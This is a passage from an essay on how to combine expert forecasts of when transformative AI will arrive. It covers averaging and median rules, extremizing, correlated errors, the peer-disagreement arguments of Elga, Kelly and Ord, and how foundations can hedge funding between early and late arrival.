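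In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement between experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and each expert's own uncertainty each account for roughly half of the total variation in forecasts across all questions. With that split, averaging the experts' distributions produces a pooled distribution with twice the typical expert's variance, which makes it about 1.4 times as wide as the typical expert's distribution.

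This extra width can be a fault, because the average of well-calibrated forecasts is generally underconfident. (A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, things they call 30% likely happen 30% of the time.) Partly for this reason, some of the studies that Wang and colleagues review prefer averaging dates. But the extra width helps if the forecasters are overconfident. When Carlini asked people about AI only two years ahead, they gave ranges that were far too narrow, so the extra width probably helps more than it hurts for AI timelines.

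### Gamma curves in the AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts averages probabilities after Grace and colleagues fit a curve to each respondent's three answers. The curve is a cumulative gamma distribution, which starts at 0% and rises towards 100%. Two numbers set its shape and how far it stretches over time. Grace and colleagues choose the numbers that minimize the squared gaps between the curve and that respondent's stated probabilities.

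A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can match two of a respondent's answers exactly but usually not all three. Adamczewski found that a poor fit often matches two of the answers and misses the other badly. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The squared error is small, but the odds rise from 9 to 1 to thousands to one. He estimates that more than 15% of the fits are extremely poor. A gamma curve also can't represent the view that the event may never happen, because it always approaches 100%.

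These faults hardly affect the survey's 50% date. When Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points, the pooled forecast barely changed, perhaps because most of the original fits were acceptable.

The pooling rule matters more, especially in the tails. For both HLMI and FAOL, the median gives lower probabilities than the average in the early years and higher ones later. With averaging, the chance of HLMI reaches 80% in 2110 and the chance of FAOL in 2843, so averaging the two questions together would give a date between those. Adamczewski's combined forecast uses the median and reaches 80% in 2103, earlier than either.

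The 50% date is less sensitive. Drawing straight lines between his published points suggests that averaging the two questions would put it around 2080, compared with 2073 for his median. Including FAOL pushes the date roughly three decades past 2047, switching from the average to the median makes it several years earlier, and changing the curves hardly moves it.

Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is better than the average. He chose the median because taking the median of the dates gives the same curve as taking the median of the probabilities. He couldn't average the dates because a few enormous answers would dominate the result. He also couldn't take the geometric mean of odds directly, because many respondents gave 0% or 100%. When he capped the extreme answers so that he could use this method, he found that averaging probabilities is roughly equivalent to limiting all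 answers to between 10% and 90% and then taking the geometric mean of odds. He considers that a severe cap, since half the respondents had been asked for the dates at which they would give exactly those probabilities.

The shaded band around the published curve is narrow because so many people answered, which lets AI Impacts measure the average forecast precisely. The individual forecasts vary far more widely than the band. In Adamczewski's combined data, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for full automation by 2048.

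### Separate evidence and shared evidence

A basket contains a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one at random and tosses it, and it lands heads. Anyone who sees this should give a 2/3 chance that it is the two-headed coin. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, ask what to conclude when two people both report 2/3. If they saw the same toss, the answer is still 2/3. If they saw different tosses of the same coin, it has landed heads twice, and the answer is 4/5. The forecasts are the same in both cases, so no rule that uses only the forecasts can be right in both.

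Forecasters with separate evidence should therefore be more confident together than they are on average. Extremizing is an adjustment for this, which moves the pooled probability closer to 0% or 100%. A common method raises the pooled odds to a power d greater than 1:

P = O^d / (1 + O^d)

With d = 1.5, the geometric means for Ana, Ben and Carl change from 21%, 52% and 77% to 12%, 53% and 86%. Satopää and colleagues report that extremizing has improved forecasts of international events. In their model, the right amount of extremizing increases with the number of forecasters and their expertise, and decreases the more they collaborate and share sources.

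*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) applies this idea to AI timelines. It argues that a reader who finds ten essays that put the chance of transformative AGI within 20 years at about 20% should settle on less than 20%, because the essays draw on different sources. But the right adjustment depends on the probability the essays' authors started from. Suppose two authors start at 50% and separate evidence brings each down to 20%. Each piece of evidence divides the odds by four, so together they lower the probability to 6%. If the authors instead start at 10%, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 2.25, and together they raise the probability to 36%. Satopää and colleagues' model starts from 50%, which is a strange starting point for the arrival of a new technology by a particular date. Someone who starts from a low prior, such as Davidson's, has no reason to extremize 20%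 downwards.

AI forecasters also share much of their evidence. Lifland and colleagues all moved their forecasts to 2027 after a single METR estimate, so treating their forecasts as independent would count that estimate several times.

Shared errors also limit what a large survey can add. If all forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between any two people's errors is r, then averaging n of them is as accurate as averaging this many independent forecasters:

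n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the errors of the 1,714 people who gave dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, averaging their forecasts is only as accurate as averaging about 10 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, the number falls to 2. Nobody knows the true correlation, but researchers who use the same models and read the same papers probably share some errors. In 1906, Francis Galton collected 787 guesses of an ox's weight at a competition, and the middle guess was within nine pounds of the truth. Some people guessed too high and others too low, so their errors largely cancelled. But if AI researchers all overlook the same obstacle, surveying more of them will not correct the error.

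### Weighting by past accuracy

Giving better forecasters more weight seems an obvious improvement. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) describes Roger Cooke's 1991 method, which first tests experts on other questions, then gives more weight to those whose stated probabilities match how often things happen and whose answers are informative. Another approach bases weights on the size of past errors. If forecasters' errors are unbiased and independent, the best weight is inversely proportional to the variance of the errors, so a forecaster whose errors are typically twice as large as another's gets a quarter of the weight.

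In practice, equal weights are hard to beat. Wang and colleagues call this the forecast combination puzzle, because better-informed weights should do better. The usual explanation is that estimating weights from a limited record adds errors, which can exceed the benefit. In M4, a large forecasting competition, an equal-weight average came third for yearly data.

When AI timeline forecasts are weighted by track record, the weights also depend on which record is used. Superforecasters earned their reputation on geopolitical questions, but Todd found that they underestimated recent AI progress more than AI experts did. Even a record on AI questions may not distinguish between forecasters whose timelines are far apart. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long METR's 80% time horizon would be by the end of the year. The median answers were 3.4 hours for experts,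 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. Asked when it would reach eight hours, the same groups gave medians of 2030, 2028 and 2037. Weighting the groups by their accuracy on the first question would give them nearly equal weights, although their median answers to the second are up to nine years apart.

Most research on combining forecasts concerns quantities with many past outcomes, such as sales, electricity demand, inflation and the spread of disease, so researchers can test different rules on hundreds of cases and keep the one that works. Very few forecasts of events decades away have been scored, and none of the arrival of human-level AI, so when Epoch AI combined published timeline models, it had to rely on weights people chose by judgement.

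The passing years do provide some evidence about how to weight the forecasters. Suppose 2030 ends without human-level AI, an outcome to which Ana had given a 40% chance, Ben 80% and Carl 95%. If the three started with equal weights, then by Bayes's theorem their weights should now be in the ratio 40 to 80 to 95. Given that human-level AI has not arrived, their original forecasts imply chances of 50%, 44% and 16% that it arrives by 2040. The new weights give a pooled probability of 33%. Going back to equal weights would give 37%, but would ignore the fact that Ana had given the lowest probability to what happened.

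## Does expert disagreement call for a wide distribution?

A reader who pools other people's forecasts has already decided that those people deserve some weight. Toby Ord thinks their disagreement should also affect how sure the reader is. In *Broad Timelines*, his March 2026 essay for Forethought, he argues that anyone facing lasting disagreement among experts should spread probability over a wide range of dates. The argument has four premises:

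1. Well-informed people disagree widely about when transformative AI will arrive, and new evidence has not ended the disagreement.
2. Someone with a narrow forecast has to give very little chance to the possibility that some of their epistemic peers see the question more clearly. (An epistemic peer is someone as well informed and as good at judging the question as you are.)
3. Peers do see more clearly about half the time.
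4. Many of the experts themselves have wide distributions.

Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. In this forecast, he counts AI as transformative only if it could take over the world and is already doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress.

### How far to move towards a peer

The claim that you see more clearly than any one peer only half the time is hard to dispute, because it follows almost directly from what a peer is. With more peers, the chance that you see most clearly is lower. If you are one of ten equally good forecasters who name ten different years, your year has a 1 in 10 chance of being the closest. Even the closest year may be far off, since all ten could be too early or too late.

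How you should respond to this is less clear. The philosopher David Christensen imagines two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads. One calculates that each share is $43, and the other calculates $45. If they are equally good at arithmetic, neither has any reason to favour their own answer. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) extends this to disagreements in general and calls it the equal weight view.

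Elga's main argument uses horse races. You and a friend, whom you consider an equally good judge, watch a long series of races and each judge which horse won. Suppose you are 70% confident that you are right whenever you disagree. After 100 disagreements, you would expect to have been right about 70 times, so you would be almost certain that you were the better judge. But nobody has told you who won any of the races, and you have learned only that your friend often disagrees with you. Elga concludes that 70% was too high from the start.

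Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that this ignores the evidence behind the opinions. In one of his cases, the evidence supports a probability of 30%, but two peers misread it and arrive at 70% and 90%. Under the equal weight view, they should both move to 80%, which would then be a reasonable belief. Kelly finds it implausible that two people can make a baseless opinion reasonable by telling each other what they think. On his alternative, the Total Evidence View, what is reasonable to believe depends on both the original evidence and the peers' opinions about it.

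The same could happen with AI. Two forecasters might both assume that METR's time horizons on software tests apply to every office job, with one giving human-level AI a 70% chance of arriving by 2030 and the other 90%. Averaging their forecasts would not correct the assumption they share.

Elga and Kelly disagree much less about a reader who cannot assess the evidence. Kelly accepts that someone who knows only how opinion is distributed among equally good judges should weigh them equally. So both would tell that reader to pool the forecasts, which gives a wide distribution when the forecasts are far apart. Their dispute matters more for people like Kokotajlo and Erdil, who have studied the arguments in detail. Kelly would let whichever of them has read the evidence correctly move less than halfway towards the other, but Elga would not allow this as long as each regards the other as a peer.

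### Who counts as a peer

Under Elga's demanding test, you count someone as a peer on a question if, before working through it, you think the two of you would be equally likely to be mistaken if you disagreed. You can also take account of the circumstances. If you know that your friend can't think straight in hot weather and you disagree on a hot day, you can trust your own answer more.

For AI timelines, the most important circumstance is what evidence each expert has seen. METR's staff read evidence about Anthropic's research that the company redacted from the published report, so an outsider should give their views on how fast that research is speeding up more weight than the views of people who haven't read it.

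It also matters how absurd an answer looks. If your share of a modest dinner comes to $28 and your friend says $280, you can reasonably trust your own arithmetic. But Elga adds that if your friend finds your answer just as absurd, and each of you has been wrong in about half of such cases, you should go back to giving both answers equal weight. In 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, a podcast interview recorded in July 2026, the host Rob Wiblin told Ord that he felt some disbelief that AGI could take until the 2040s. Many readers of *AI 2027* felt the same disbelief about its early dates. Such reactions have a poor record in this field. For example, Gary Marcus dismissed Eric Schmidt's prediction about mathematics just over a year before an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

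Critics of equal weight worry that it would leave us with no firm opinions on any hard question. Elga replies that in messy real disputes, people often don't regard their opponents as peers, because they also disagree about many related questions. Kokotajlo and Erdil, for example, disagree about whether software can keep improving itself on a fixed supply of chips and how quickly AI's current weaknesses will disappear. Each could conclude that the other is wrong about most of the questions relevant to when human-level AI will arrive, and so is not a peer.

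That reply makes it too easy to dismiss anyone with a consistent but different view. Accuracy on settled questions is a fairer test of who is a peer. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI early and those who expected it later predicted benchmark scores about equally well. This evidence is limited, but it gives neither group a reason to ignore the other.

Ord wants to include economists, who have studied earlier waves of automation, and psychologists, as well as AI researchers. He argues that no single person can judge all the insights these fields contribute. That is a good reason to listen to all of them, but a poor reason to weight their dates equally. Economists may be better at judging how long companies take to adopt a technology, and AI researchers at judging when it will work. Someone forecasting an economic milestone could take the invention date from AI researchers and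 add the delay estimated by economists, instead of averaging the two groups' dates, which each rest partly on guesses about the other group's subject.

Deferring to peers can also hide the disagreement that justified it. Suppose Ana's own reasoning gives a median of 2030 and Ben's gives 2050. If each moves halfway towards the other and publishes only a median, both will say 2040. A reader will see two experts who agree and may settle on a narrow range around 2040, although neither expert found the arguments for that date convincing. Some forecasters guard against this by publishing probabilities close to what they would believe without deferring.

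### How wide the experts' own forecasts are

Ord's best example of an expert with a wide distribution is Kokotajlo, because he is known for predicting early dates. At the time of the interview, Kokotajlo's 80% interval ran from nine months to 14 years, so the upper end was nearly 20 times the lower. Ord also cites forecasts that Epoch AI collected in 2023, in which every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide.

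However, some people who know the technology well make narrow forecasts. Ord quotes Amodei, who said in early 2025 that AI equivalent to a country of highly intelligent people would arrive "almost certainly no later than 2030".

The AI Impacts survey that Ord uses is weaker evidence. The average curve from the survey has an 80% interval that runs from four years after the survey to more than a century after it. But averaging the curves of people who disagree gives a wide result even if each of them is quite sure. The survey is therefore better evidence that experts disagree than that each of them is uncertain.

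Wiblin also thinks the AI Futures Project has modelled early arrival in much more detail than late arrival, so its probabilities for late dates may reflect little more than a sense that AI could take a lot longer. He couldn't tell whether a late date meant that the technology was very hard to build or that a war had destroyed civilisation, though Ord doubted that the forecasters had war in mind. A rough guess is still better than giving late dates no probability, but it's of limited use for planning, because a technical obstacle and a war call for different preparations.

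If forecasters have already widened their distributions out of respect for each other, their width also partly repeats the evidence from their disagreement.

### Disagreements that are not about dates

Some of the disagreement comes from people emphasising different parts of the same distribution. Someone worried about AI may say it could transform the world within a few years. A more cautious person may say 10 to 20 years is more likely than a few years. Ord notes that both statements are true on his distribution, so two people could argue about them without disagreeing about any probability.

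Forecasters can also appear to disagree because they define human-level AI differently. Suppose two forecasters agree that AI will be able to do all desk work in 2032 and all physical work in 2042. One gives 2032 as the date of human-level AI because she counts only desk work, and the other gives 2042 because he counts physical work too. A reader who averages their dates gets 2037, with a ten-year spread that comes entirely from the definitions and reflects no uncertainty about when AI will have these abilities.

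A similar problem arises when some people forecast when AI *could* arrive and others when it *will*. Ord thinks the possibility that people decide not to build transformative AI is enough on its own to give at least a 10% chance that it won't have arrived by 2040. The AI Futures Project's forecasts leave out such decisions, because they now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Ord objects that nobody can show a "could" forecast to be wrong, because its author can always blame a pause in development. Wiblin defended "could" dates as deadlines, because society has to decide whether to build such systems before it becomes possible. They are useful for that decision, but a researcher choosing between a quick fix and a slow, more ambitious approach to alignment needs to know how much time there will actually be, including any pause.

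Differences like these explain only part of the gap between early and late forecasts. Kokotajlo and Erdil gave very different probabilities in November even though they were discussing the same event.

### What strong evidence does to the width

Ord's argument depends on experts continuing to disagree, so his distribution should change if they converge. Forecasts have shifted a lot before. According to Forethought, the average Metaculus forecast for AGI fell from about 50 years away to about five years away within a five-year period. Ord also cites the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, who observed that people who call their timelines "long" now often mean 10 or 20 years.

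Ord published his distribution eight months before METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Suppose such a result is four times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2031 as if it doesn't. Ord gave about a 20% chance to arrival within five years, which is odds of 1 to 4. Updating on the result would make the odds even and move his median from 2038 to 2031.

The late end of his interval would move much less in proportion. If he had spread his probability after 2038 evenly over the logarithm of the wait, the date by which he gives a 90% chance of arrival would move from 2126 to about 2100. So strong evidence can bring the median seven years closer and still leave an 80% interval of more than 70 years. Such evidence narrows the distribution only if it also bears on late dates, for instance by showing that no major obstacle remains.

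Ord would probably think a factor of four is too high. He thinks AI research involves much more than programming and simple experiments, and in July he saw little evidence that AI could supply the major ideas that may still be missing. METR estimated how fast one company is progressing, which does not directly address that doubt.

Recent shifts in expert opinion are another reason to be cautious about narrowing the distribution. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls making a video about why many experts' timelines had lengthened over the previous year. By the time he published it, opinion was already moving the other way. Someone who had narrowed their distribution around the consensus at either point would soon have had to revise it.

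### The median inside a wide distribution

People who are advised to have a wide distribution still have to decide where to put its median. In the table, only the median changes, and Ord's 80% interval of 3 to 100 years stays the same. Probability is spread evenly over the logarithm of the wait between 3 years and the median, and likewise between the median and 100 years.

| Median wait | Chance within 5 years | Chance within 10 years |
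|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 39% | 57% |
| 12 years (Ord's) | 25% | 45% |
| 30 years | 19% | 31% |

The 25% is slightly higher than Ord's figure of about 20% because his curve has a different shape. Even so, three people could all give the range "3 to 100 years" while one thinks arrival within five years is twice as likely as another does.

Ord bases his median on his views about AI, which he explained to 80,000 Hours. AI keeps mastering benchmarks, but nobody knows whether it must master one more or ten more to reach human-level ability. He also expects growth in computing power to slow around 2030. If more computing power has not produced extremely capable AI by the early 2030s, he thinks that would suggest something else is needed, perhaps a new research idea.

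Wiblin found the late dates hard to accept, since even on conservative projections developers would have 10,000 times as much computing power by 2040. A reader who agrees with Wiblin could accept everything Ord says about peers and still choose a much earlier median. Pooling forecasts also requires judgment, because someone has to decide whose to include. Ord thinks averaging the 2023 distributions of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil would be a reasonable approach, but adding a second forecaster who agreed with Erdil would make the result later.

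### Pooled disagreement and ignorance

A wide distribution can come from combining informed views or from having no view. The two distributions can look similar on a graph but give very different probabilities for the next few years.

Take the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo gave it more than 50% and Erdil about 20%, so averaging their forecasts gives at least 35%. A forecaster who claims to know nothing might instead use one of the vague priors, treating them as priors for this event:

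| Source of the forecast | Chance before 2029 |
|---|---|
| Average of Kokotajlo and Erdil | 35% or more |
| Log-uniform prior over waits of 1 to 100 years | 15% |
| Laplace's rule, counting failed years since 1956 | 3% |
| Even spread over the next 100 years | 2% |

The average is higher because Kokotajlo and Erdil both took account of what AI can do in 2026, which none of the vague priors does. A policymaker who hears that experts disagree and concludes that "nobody knows" might adopt something like the 3%, although both experts give much higher probabilities.

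A vague prior can give a higher probability than experts do. In 1972 only one of the 63 computer scientists in Michie's poll expected adult human-level AI within ten years, while the log-uniform prior would have given it a 50% chance. The scientists had good reason to think that the machines of the time were far from human level, and someone who set their opinions aside would have ignored that knowledge.

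The two kinds of forecast also change by different amounts as time passes. If 2028 ends without such AI, a reader who gave Kokotajlo and Erdil equal weight should raise Erdil's weight to about 62%, because Erdil gave that outcome an 80% chance and Kokotajlo gave it at most 50%. Under Laplace's rule, two more years without such AI lower the chance for the following year only from 1 in 72 to 1 in 74.

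### Not knowing the date is no reason to wait

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes the common mistake of arguing that a situation is completely uncertain and concluding that it will therefore be fine. He says people did this with AI timelines for years, going from having no idea when AI would arrive to assuming that it would not be soon.

Alexander was responding to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would do, that disaster is only one of many distant possibilities for AI, and that we should go ahead with it. Cowen's examples are a fair warning against confidence in any detailed story about the future, but they give no reason to think that bad outcomes are unlikely. Alexander compares the situation to astronomers spotting an alien starship 100 miles long heading for Earth.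 We would have no idea what it was going to do, and that would be a reason to worry.

Alexander suggests giving a probability of 50% to a statement you know nothing about. A forecaster can't apply this rule separately to each arrival date, because giving 50% to AI arriving by 2036 and 50% to it arriving by 2046 would mean it has no chance of arriving in the ten years between. The forecaster has to divide probability among dates in some way, and total uncertainty doesn't determine how.

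Ord warns governments against two mistakes. The first is to pick the most convenient date that some expert finds credible. He compares this to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, but carries on as before because experts also find it credible that it won't. The second is to wait until the experts agree. Ord expects the uncertainty to last until transformative AI is almost here, when only crude, hurried responses will be possible.

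A sensible mayor would prepare for both an early and a late eruption. Barriers to divert the lava take years to build, so the town needs an evacuation plan for the coming year. But if the mayor makes only that plan and the volcano stays quiet for ten years, the town will have wasted the time it had to build barriers.

### Hedging towards early arrival

Ord thinks society should put somewhat more effort into preparing for early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because the world will be least ready then. Work done now is also more valuable because few people are doing it. He believes governments give far too little attention to early dates, while people who already work on AI safety may be betting on them rather than just hedging.

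Some people accept that distributions should be wide but still think most of this work should aim at early arrival. One reader of Ord's essay, who gave a 50% chance that AI research would be fully automated within five years, argued that a world that still resembles today's is easier to plan for. The reader added that work aimed at early arrival usually remains useful if AI comes later. Another reader suspected that such work does more harm than this implies, because AI companies have used the belief that AI is coming soon to justify pushing the technology forward.

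The benefits do carry over for some projects. For example, a method for detecting deception in AI systems may be as useful in 2036 as in 2028. They carry over less well for projects that depend on current conditions. By 2035 the United States will have had at least one more presidential election, different companies may lead the field, and American export controls may have helped China build a stronger chip industry. Ord points out that building a European alternative to American AI makes no sense if transformative AI is two years away, but could be the most important project of all if it is ten years away.

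Suppose a slow project has a probability p of becoming worthless because AI arrives before it pays off. It is then a better choice than a quick project if it would be worth more than 1 / (1 − p) times as much when AI doesn't arrive first. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect and that transformative AI has about a 20% chance of arriving by then, so the book would have to be worth more than 1.25 times as much as the quick project. At p = 50%, it would have to be worth more than twice as much. If quick work is also three times as valuable now because so few people are doing it, these thresholds rise to 3.75 and 6.

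According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), a summary of his interview, Ord thinks that some slow projects have 10 or even 100 times the impact of quicker ones, which would easily exceed these thresholds. He co-founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income to effective charities and has gained more than 10,000 members in 17 years. But Giving What We Can succeeded, and many new organisations never grow. If a slow project has a one in ten chance of achieving ten times as much as a quick one, and otherwise achieves nothing, its expected value is only equal to that of the quick one, even before allowing for the arrival of AI.

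Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be the best about half the time after they account for AI timelines. He also warns against choosing a plan to avoid regret. Someone whose five-year project becomes pointless in its fourth year may feel foolish, but the decision could still have been right given what they knew.

### Planning for the median year

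Suppose a foundation has $10 million to divide between emergency measures, which help only if transformative AI arrives within five years, and a new research field, which helps only if it arrives later. Both have diminishing returns, and quadrupling the spending on either one only doubles the good it does. If AI comes early, the world will be less prepared, so money spent on emergency measures will do twice as much good as the same amount spent on the research field would do if AI came late.

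Ord's median estimate for the arrival of AI is 2038. A foundation that plans only for that year will spend everything on the research field. If it instead uses his 20% chance that AI arrives within five years, it can compare different ways of dividing the money. Spending x million dollars on the field has a value of the square root of x if AI comes late, and spending x million on emergency measures has a value of twice the square root of x if AI comes early.

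| Emergency measures | Research field | Value if AI comes early | Value if AI comes late | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $10 million | 0 | 3.16 | 2.53 |
| $2 million | $8 million | 2.83 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| $5 million | $5 million | 4.47 | 2.24 | 2.68 |
| $10 million | $0 | 6.32 | 0 | 1.26 |

The best plan spends $2 million on emergency measures and is worth 12% more than the plan for the median year. The foundation should fund these measures even though it thinks they will probably prove unnecessary.

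The best division changes quickly with the probability of early arrival. Emergency measures should get $5.4 million if that probability is 35% and $8 million if it is 50%. Two foundations with wide distributions could therefore divide their money in nearly opposite ways.

The mix also depends on diminishing returns. If every extra dollar did as much good as the one before, the foundation should put all its money into the project with the higher expected value. At a 20% chance of early arrival, that is the research field. Individuals often face a choice more like this, because nobody can spend a fifth of a career on an emergency and the rest on founding a research field. Ord therefore recommends that people specialise. Someone who can achieve something useful this year should do that, and someone with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years should not give it up just because AI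 might arrive first. Governments and funders then have to check that somebody is preparing for each plausible date.
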